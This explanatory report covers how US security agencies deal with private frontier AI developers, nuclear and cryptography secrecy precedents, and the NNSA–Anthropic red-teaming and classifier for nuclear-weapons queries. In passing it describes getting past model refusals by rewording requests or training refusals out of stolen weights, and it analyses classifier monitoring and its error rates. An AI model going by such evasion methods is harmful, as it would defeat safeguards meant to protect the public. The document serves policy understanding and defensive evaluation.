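# National security agencies and the private development of superintelligence, including AI with nuclear and cyber-offensive uses

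## Why would security agencies concern themselves with private AI companies?

Private companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) sell these systems to programmers, office workers and the general public. In the last few years, the companies have also had to deal with the intelligence, defence, nuclear-weapons and export-control agencies of the United States and a few other governments. Political writers use the term "national security state" for such agencies and the secrecy rules and emergency powers at their disposal.

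Private companies developed AI first, and security agencies have since had to work out what they want from those companies and what the law lets them demand. The first nuclear weapons, by contrast, came out of a government programme, so officials did not have to ask a company for early access.

### Models, weights and superintelligence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far. As the field advances, a model can lose that label within a year. Developers train such a model through a very long computation in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts and answers well. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them effectively has the model without having paid to train it, and can try to remove the restraints the developer built in. Unlike a stolen fighter aircraft, a stolen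 model can be duplicated, and the thief can run as many copies as he has computer chips for. This is one reason the officials who control chip exports matter here.

Superintelligence, in the technical sense, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It is still hypothetical. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar meant this kind of AI when they proposed a ban in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Company heads use the word the same way. Around 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human ability. They argued that people could lose control of even a system that behaves as they intend if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει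 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company also expects states to take a growing interest in the strongest systems because of national security and competitiveness.

### The US government's new word for AI

Since 29 September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had an official meaning in the United States, which has little to do with the technical one. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed that day, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. Statutes keep the old wording, and agencies do not have to revise earlier regulations and contracts.

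Trump had tried out the change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" a week before at the United Nations, where he complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed the order in full and gave a less flattering motive, which was that AI had become unpopular. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

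For now, the new term "Super Intelligence" means exactly what "artificial intelligence" did. The order borrows the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that humans set. A program that sorts spam would arguably qualify. The notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* show that an earlier Trump order, from January 2025, relied on the same provision. Under this definition, the United States has had Super Intelligence for decades, although nobody is known to have it yet in the technical sense.

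The order may still lead to a new definition. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence", with advice on whether the new definition should replace the statutory one. No draft seems to have been published by 2 December. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the order leaves open whether the proposal will become public, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Only Congress can change the statute, and Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They may not make the president's proposal a priority.

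Trump has kept pushing the term "super intelligence". On 8 October he posted that the White House regards people who say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) pointed out that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

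The president chose an existing term of art, as Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) both pointed out, and this causes practical confusion. On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which concerns controls and audits for frontier models that companies are already training and deploying. Readers who take the title in the technical sense will think the accord is about machines beyond human ability. The opposite mistake is to read the Sanders and Casar bill in the official sense, which would make it a ban on all AI, including spam filters. Spelling is usually the best clue, because the government's synonym for AI is written as two capitalised words and the hypothetical technology as one word.

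### Who the agencies are

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications, helps protect government systems against intruders and, according to its *Mission & Combat Support*, enables operations on computer networks. A model that is good at finding software flaws is therefore both a threat to the NSA's work and a possible tool for it. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's Director also decides which models' hacking abilities pass a classified threshold.

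The Director of National Intelligence oversees the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community, divides up much of their money and sets their priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The Director's office, ODNI, describes its core mission as intelligence integration, which means getting those organisations to work as one team. The current Director, Jay Clayton, has also coordinated the administration's AI policy since October 2026, when CBS News published *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

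The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, runs the armed forces and buys what they use, including AI. The NSA is part of it. The department has had "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Its scientists know which facts about bombs are secret, so they can judge whether a chatbot's answer reveals any of them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and pipelines defend theirs.

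The last two bodies on the list are in the Commerce Department, and neither is a spy agency or a military one. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology, chiefly through licences and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special permission to buy. Its decisions strongly affect AI because training and running a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, though none had shipped by then. In November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in data centres abroad.

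The other body is the government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Its new name is the title of NIST's official description of its tasks, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security, and develops test methods with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

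CAISSI is small for its duties. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published in Spanish by América TeVé, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that political staff could now soften or bury its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

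### Theft, dangerous use and dependence

Security agencies have three main concerns about private AI companies. One is theft of model weights, which are an AI developer's most valuable property. The policy statement of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the weights would skip years of research and gain whatever military use the model has. Theft need not begin with a break-in. Lau and colleagues recount an October 2026 New York Times report about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. US intelligence officials believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. That case involves chips, but any company that holds something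 a rival state wants can expect similar attention.

The second concern is dangerous use, by a customer or by anyone else who gets access. Officials saw a concrete example in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could discover thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. This would show attackers where to strike faster than defenders could make repairs. Anthropic held back public release and first gave a preview to about 150 organisations that matter for cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Because Anthropic did this voluntarily, it is only partly reassuring to security officials, since another company might have chosen differently.

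Security agencies also have reason to be concerned about the government's dependence on private companies. A government that builds its services or weapons around a private model needs the supplier to stay in business, keep the model working and continue to agree to the government's intended uses. America.gov, the federal information portal that Trump unveiled in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and MeriTalk reported plans to add passport renewals and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. If either company withdrew, citizens would find the website broken, but a military headquarters that relied on a private model could lose it in the middle of an operation.

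Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. Early access for 150 defenders gives them time to fix their software, but also gives thieves 150 more organisations whose accounts they can try to take over. The president saw a risk in delay too, and held up a stricter draft of the June order because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

### What "nuclear-capable AI" means

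"Nuclear-capable AI" has no settled meaning, and people use the term in two ways. It can refer to AI that might help someone obtain a nuclear weapon by supplying knowledge they lack. That risk depends on what information a model provides and to whom, and the remedy is to test models and limit their answers. The term can also refer to AI that states use in nuclear forces or weapons work, such as software that sifts warnings of an attack or helps scientists simulate an ageing warhead. The questions there are whether the software is reliable and which decisions stay with people. A modest program with no general abilities could be nuclear-capable in this second sense, while a highly capable chatbot might not qualify in either. CAISI's published list of priorities names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons. So much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret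 that an unclassified test could assess only a limited part of the risk.

A looser comparison treats AI itself as something like a nuclear weapon, a source of power so great that the first country to get it will dominate the rest. Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, draws on this association by likening the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares two government programmes and does not claim that AI is as destructive as a bomb. But the analogy also suggests state ownership, since the Manhattan Project belonged to the state.

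### How far involvement can go

Governments have many options between leaving the companies alone and owning them. It helps to list these in order of how much freedom the company gives up.

1. Being informed. Under President Joe Biden the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new testing division at Commerce, as América TeVé recalls.
2. Testing. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before deployment, which the government announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
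3. Advising. CAISSI works on guidelines for securing AI systems and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
4. Restricting release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 that the government should have authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.
5. Dictating terms of supply. Commerce decides which Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and had approved about two dozen as buyers or server assemblers.
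6. Directing the work. In the Genesis Mission the government sets the goals and supplies federal scientific data for training new models.
7. Owning it. The US government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, even where private contractors ran them.

Some of these examples are imperfect. Amodei's is a proposal, the H200 licences govern a chipmaker's sales rather than an AI developer's, and the Genesis Mission is the government's own programme rather than one it took over from a company. Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or full operational control of a company or its work, is at the far end of the range, and no leading American AI developer has been nationalised.

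A company's place on this scale is also separate from whether it had a choice. The NSA can assess a model's hacking abilities whether or not the developer agrees, although an assessment alone takes little freedom away. Companies that sign the September accord accept much more, including outside auditors and an independent board committee, but signing is voluntary. Arnold & Porter warns its clients not to be too reassured by this. A government department can copy a voluntary promise into its purchasing contracts, and a court may come to treat it as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

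## How did governments take control of nuclear technology and cryptography, and do the precedents fit AI?

American officials have tried at least twice before to keep a powerful new field of science under government control. They mostly succeeded with nuclear technology, but by 2000 they had lost most of the control they wanted over cryptography, the science of making messages unreadable to outsiders. AI resembles both in some ways, so laws that worked for nuclear materials such as plutonium might do very little to control AI software.

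### The nuclear precedent

Secrecy in nuclear physics began with the physicists. Scientists in Berlin discovered fission in late 1938, and in April 1940 American researchers agreed among themselves to stop publishing papers that might help Germany, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Manhattan Project imposed much tighter rules from August 1942. But a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading American physicists no longer appeared in the journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

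After the war the US Congress had to decide how much of this system to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, gave priority to the free exchange of basic science. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and his committee rewrote the bill to emphasize control. That summer Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can release energy in a chain reaction. The patent section reprinted in NSA's *New Laws* bars patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for making fissionable material, and revokes existing ones in return for compensation.

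The act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the government has released the data. Ordinary information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A physicist without a government job, working from library books, can write a document that he may not lawfully circulate. On its face, the definition would also cover a bomb design written by a chatbot, and the NNSA now tests AI models for such answers.

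Arvin Quist's history of classification describes the 1946 act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. The 1946 act moved control from the Army to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Anyone who worked with Restricted Data needed a clearance. The FBI investigated the person's character, associations and loyalty before the commission decided whether to grant access.

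By 1953 companies wanted to build reactors, and President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own and run reactors under licence and see some Restricted Data if they accepted the commission's security rules. But section 52 kept nuclear material, including reactor fuel, in government ownership until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

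The government kept control of nuclear weapons work through an arrangement officials call government-owned, contractor-operated. It owns the site and the weapons, while a university or company employs the staff and runs the laboratory day to day. The University of California ran the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory this way in 1979, but the laboratory's scientists were still bound by government secrecy rules. That December, Livermore began investigating one of its physicists, Hugh DeWitt, partly because he had allegedly included classified information in a court statement. The Energy Department then reportedly declassified the information, and the laboratory's security manager noted that some people thought this would make DeWitt harder to prosecute.

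### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

DeWitt had written his statement for the best-known court case testing the Restricted Data rules against free speech. Early in 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to classified documents. vLex's *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that the government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, and the magazine refused. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that the government's theory was unusual because it did not require proof that anyone had leaked or classified anything. The government had to show only that the article met the definition of Restricted Data and that the publishers had the state of mind the statute required.

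American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were about the past and no specific statute had forbidden their publication. He did not think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country some time. He blocked publication because wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo, whereas a later court could lift a wrongful ban.

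The ban lasted six months and nineteen days. In September 1979 another newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, and the House Committee on Government Operations called its value as a precedent unclear.

The case also showed how awkward secrecy law is to enforce. To win the injunction, the government filed a public statement by Defense Secretary Harold Brown that Morland had described the basic principles correctly, which told anyone who later read the article that it was sound. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. The Energy Department's lawyer replied that this might very well be true.

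### The cryptography precedent

The NSA had no equivalent of Restricted Data for cryptography. Governments had kept advanced cryptography largely to themselves until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish powerful new methods. In 1977 NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already looked for such a directive and found none. The House committee later found no law supporting the claim and no evidence that ideas in cryptography were born classified.

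That same year an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its coming symposium might break arms-export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The Patent Office also issued secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. It withdrew both orders in 1978 after public protests.

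The NSA then sought voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review. It proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA could then suggest cuts or delays. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could also decline to take part, or ignore the advice. The only dissenter was Davida, a member of the group, who feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

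By 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them and resolved both cases with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. A law-journal article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, declared the scheme a failure and called for legislation. Even its partial success depended on special conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the papers, since cryptography was its daily business.

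Export law gave the government more power. In the 1990s it treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one to "export" his academic paper, his program and even his instructions in plain English. He sued. In December 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Under its rules, a programmer could print source code, the human-readable text of a program, in a book without a licence, but needed one to put the same text on a floppy disk. Posting it on the internet counted as an export if a foreign national could read it, even one living in the United States.

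A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations, since both let experts state an idea precisely and check it. She held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint without the necessary safeguards, because officials had unlimited discretion, the President could delay an application indefinitely, and rejected applicants could not go to court. Her majority was shaky, because the judge who supplied the second vote, according to Internet Library, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code often expresses nothing.

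In September 1999 the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). His victory lasted in practice, as the government relaxed the export rules in January 2000. But the case ended without a final ruling, so the famous opinion is not a binding precedent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) shows that other appeals courts have since accepted that source code can be speech, while giving weight to what the program does when someone runs it.

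### Money, materials and copies

Whoever pays for research usually gets a say in who may see it. The government paid for the Manhattan Project and could impose secrecy on everyone involved. It had less control over cryptographers, although some relied on science grants. In 1980 the NSA objected to two grant proposals and invited the researchers to apply to it for funding instead. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway, but one award required the researcher to withhold potentially secret results for up to 60 days of review. The Pentagon's share of federal spending on basic research had also fallen, from 44% in 1952 to under 10% in 1980, according to the House committee's figures. The government has even less financial leverage over frontier AI, because private investors and customers pay for it. Officials can attach conditions to the AI they buy, but a company that does not need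 the contract can refuse them.

Nuclear control also rests on a scarce material. A country that cannot obtain enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a bomb, even if its scientists know how. Mark and Scher suggest that chips are the fissile material of AI and that advances in algorithms are its nuclear science. The analogy is partly right, because frontier developers need advanced chips and very few factories can make them. But chips are a mass-market product that the United States has approved for sale even to Chinese buyers, while plutonium has hardly any commercial buyers. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip, so a limit on chips that keeps a rival out this year may not do so in three years. Cryptography never had such a bottleneck, because almost any computer could run it.

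The products differ even more in how easily people can copy them. Someone who steals the drawings for a bomb still has to build it, and Warren thought that only a country with a large industrial base could do so. But a copied encryption program is ready to use, and so are copied model weights for anyone who has the chips to run them.

Model weights are in one respect easier to keep secret than scientific discoveries. The Senate committee behind the 1946 act admitted that atomic secrets were largely secrets of nature, which other countries could and would discover for themselves. Foreign laboratories can discover training methods in the same way, but they cannot work out the exact numbers in someone else's model, so well-guarded weights can stay secret for as long as they are valuable.

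### Staff and customers

Foreign scientists, including Enrico Fermi from Italy and Leo Szilard from Hungary, helped start the nuclear age. Once Restricted Data existed, however, the government could decide person by person who saw it, and it had little reason to fear losing customers or staff to a competitor. AI companies recruit all over the world, and many of their researchers are not American citizens. If the government treated AI methods as controlled technology, an engineer who explained one to a foreign colleague might be making a deemed export, a release of technology that the law treats as an export although nothing leaves the country. In February 1980, the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign scientists from a conference on computer technology in California. It gave way after the State Department objected, but it set conditions on what speakers could disclose. An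 AI company would have to follow such rules in every meeting, not just for the few days of a conference.

Civilian markets loosened government control of both nuclear technology and cryptography. Atomic energy had no place in most Americans' lives in 1946, so almost nobody lost money when the state took it over. The law changed within eight years, once industry saw a use for reactors. Businesses likewise came to need encryption to protect payments and records. Wallerstein pointed out in 1982 that too much secrecy in cryptography could harm national security by making banks and companies easier to attack. AI companies already have a huge civilian market, and any law that closed it would immediately hurt a great many people and government departments.

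The 1954 Atomic Energy Act is therefore a better guide for AI than the 1946 act. Proposals for a state-run AI project draw on the 1946 act, under which the state owned the nuclear material and the work. The 1954 act let firms stay private but required them to have a licence for their most dangerous equipment and to follow security rules in return for access to secrets. An AI company could accept much of that, but probably not secrecy rules for its whole research staff.

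### Papers, code and weights under free-speech law

Mark and Scher examine in detail whether the government could classify AI research as it does nuclear research, and they think classification would be hard to defend. One would expect them to take a more generous view of the government's powers, because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

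Research papers have the strongest protection. If officials classified a paper and then went to court to stop its publication, that would be a prior restraint like the one in the Progressive case. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 it could point to a weapon that everyone knew existed. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws has since given government lawyers more concrete evidence, but only about a finished model. A paper on a better way to train models could lead to damage only after several further steps.

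Source code for training and running a model probably has protection too, because engineers write it for one another to read. A court might give a company's code less protection than an academic's. Mark and Scher expect weights to have none, since the numbers instruct a machine and nobody discusses them one by one. They rely on Bernstein, which they read as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that a computer can run. But Fletcher ruled only on source code in that case and left object code undecided. She also rejected the idea that a text loses its protection because it makes a machine do something. Mark and Scher may well still be right about weights, because nobody writes them as a message.

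Requiring approval before a model's release would be easier to defend than classifying papers. Even if a court treated the model as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive if it set clear standards, required quick decisions, gave applicants access to the courts and made the government justify each refusal. The encryption rules of the 1990s failed because they lacked these safeguards, which Congress could write into a statute. Congress would have to act because courts now expect it to authorize an agency clearly before the agency claims a power of such economic and political weight. Mark and Scher find that no agency has a general power to classify AI research or to license models. Export controls on finished models raise separate questions.

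### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who find the comparison apt argue that if a technology could kill millions, a government should control it before the first disaster, and that the nuclear system shows a democracy can do so for decades. Mark and Scher note that nine states have nuclear weapons and that nobody has publicly reported a terrorist group with one. They suggest that secrecy may have helped limit the spread. Warren's reasoning that one mistake would be worse than the other also applies to AI, and he cited a warning from American scientists that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might one day raise the same conflict.

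It is doubtful how much secrecy limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, when *The Progressive* eventually published Morland's article, and only India and North Korea have claimed to have done so since. This suggests that the cost and scarcity of the materials limited the spread more than secrecy did. One case cannot settle the question, especially since Morland left out the engineering details. But if this explanation is right, the nuclear precedent supports controlling chips more than controlling research papers, and chips are harder to control than plutonium.

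Critics of the comparison have a good case on research. Fermi argued after the war that the United States would lose its scientific lead if research were not free. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review similarly warned that "security through secrecy" would weaken American technology enough to harm security itself, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). AI research is a far larger and more international field than cryptography was then, so although an NSA reviewer could read 46 cryptography papers, nobody could read every paper on machine learning.

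Their case is weaker on finished models. Anyone with a computer and some mathematics could write an encryption program, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and each releases only a few a year. In that respect frontier developers resemble the few dozen cryptographers of 1980, whom the NSA could simply ask to cooperate. The NSA's worry about a blockbuster also applies to them, since a voluntary scheme gives no warning of a dangerous model from a developer that hasn't joined.

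## How do governments find out what a model knows about nuclear weapons?

The NSA could review cryptography papers in the early 1980s because its staff knew which results were sensitive and the authors had given it the papers. Testing an AI model for nuclear knowledge is harder to arrange. The company has the model and its users' conversations, but its staff may not know which facts about bombs are secret. The NNSA does know, but it does not have the model and cannot freely read what private customers type into it.

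The agency also cannot publish its test, because an answer key on nuclear weapons would itself be a secret document. Outsiders therefore cannot check a model's score as they can on a public mathematics test. Even sharing the results is a problem, for the same reason that the Defense Secretary's statement was in the Progressive case. An NNSA scientist who told an engineer without a clearance that a chatbot had answered a bomb question correctly would be confirming Restricted Data.

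Asking a model a dangerous question and seeing whether it refuses is not enough, because developers train their models to refuse such requests, and a model that refuses may still have the information. Someone might get it by rewording the request, or by obtaining the weights and training the refusals away.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA worked together

In April 2024 Anthropic and the NNSA began to assess Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the models in a secure environment, posing as malicious users to try to get dangerous answers. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an extract from press coverage, identifies this environment as a Top Secret part of Amazon's cloud, on servers that the Energy Department already maintained. Testing the models there meant that the government did not have to send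 its secrets to Anthropic.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first made the work public that November, quoting an official who called such testing a "national security imperative". Anthropic's later account does not disclose what, if anything, the testers got from Claude.

The NNSA then used what it had learned to draw up a list of risk indicators for Anthropic, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff, who could use it without knowing how the indicators relate to building a weapon. Anthropic needed the help because a company can find it hard to tell a genuine nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot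 dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explained.

Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories as a spam filter sorts email. It had to test the classifier without showing the NNSA any real conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 artificial prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process.

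When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in the test and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier scored well, but the test was easy. Anthropic called the testing preliminary and acknowledged that the artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas real users were less predictable. Someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to make his questions look like coursework. Axios also reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If some of the same prompts served both purposes, the scores will somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy.

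### What the rates mean for millions of conversations

The published rates also suggest that the test contained only roughly 80 harmless prompts. With 300 prompts, 96.2% accuracy means about 11 errors, all of them misses, since the classifier raised no false alarms. If those misses are 5.2% of the worrying prompts, there were about 220 worrying prompts, and the rest were harmless.

A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts in a test may still raise occasional false alarms. If its false-alarm rate were 1%, it would have about a 45% chance of making no errors on the 80 prompts. If the rate were 3.7%, the chance would be about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore cannot rule out false-alarm rates of up to nearly 4% on prompts of this kind.

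Small differences in that rate matter a great deal because dangerous conversations are so rare. Suppose that people have ten million conversations with a chatbot and that 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. (Both numbers are invented.) A classifier with the published detection rate would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of innocent conversations it would flag along with them depends on the false-alarm rate:

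| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Real attempts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 95 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 1 in 2 |

The top row almost certainly overstates how often the classifier flags innocent conversations. People mostly ask chatbots about subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, which are much easier to tell from bomb-making than reactor physics is. The true rate across all conversations is probably well below 1%. But even at 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, more than 99% of the flags would be false. For about half the flags to be real, the classifier could make only one mistake in 100,000 innocent conversations. To demonstrate that rate by the same statistical standard, Anthropic would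 need to test about 300,000 innocent conversations without a single error.

The classifier raised some false alarms with real users, flagging conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together and so has more context. A second check like this can make a mediocre ratio of real attempts to false alarms tolerable. If it cleared 99 out of every 100 false alarms in the 0.1% row and kept all the real attempts, 100 false alarms would remain beside the 95 real ones, and a small team could read them all. But a company that passed its first-stage flags directly to the authorities would report thousands of students and people discussing the news.

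The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers entered during routine tests, without knowing that it was running. This is more convincing evidence than the artificial test, although professional testers may not write like real offenders. The classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic did not publish the percentage. If it were 10%, the classifier in the example would catch nine or ten of the 100 attempts.

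A classifier only detects users' attempts to get nuclear weapons information from a model, so the government cannot use it to determine what information the model could provide. The NNSA still needs to red-team each new model, because it may be able to provide useful information even if last year's version could not.

### What Biden ordered and Trump rescinded

Anthropic had volunteered for its work with the NNSA. President Biden tried to make such testing routine with the National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), which the White House (2024) issued on 24 October 2024. It told the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek to develop within 120 days the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. Radiological risks involve the spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

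The memorandum required the department to have facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. The department also had to keep a set of automated tests up to date, give human red-teamers a way to question the models, and work out the legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model into a government facility quickly and securely. Once the NNSA had a frontier model, the department had 30 days to complete a first evaluation. It had to test the model as it came and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable, since a thief or a hostile government could also train it further.

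Every year the department was to send the President a summary of its findings and say whether its testing methods were good enough. It also had to recommend any action needed to stop models from disclosing Restricted Data in breach of the Atomic Energy Act. The White House evidently took seriously the risk that a commercial chatbot would produce information that is secret by law.

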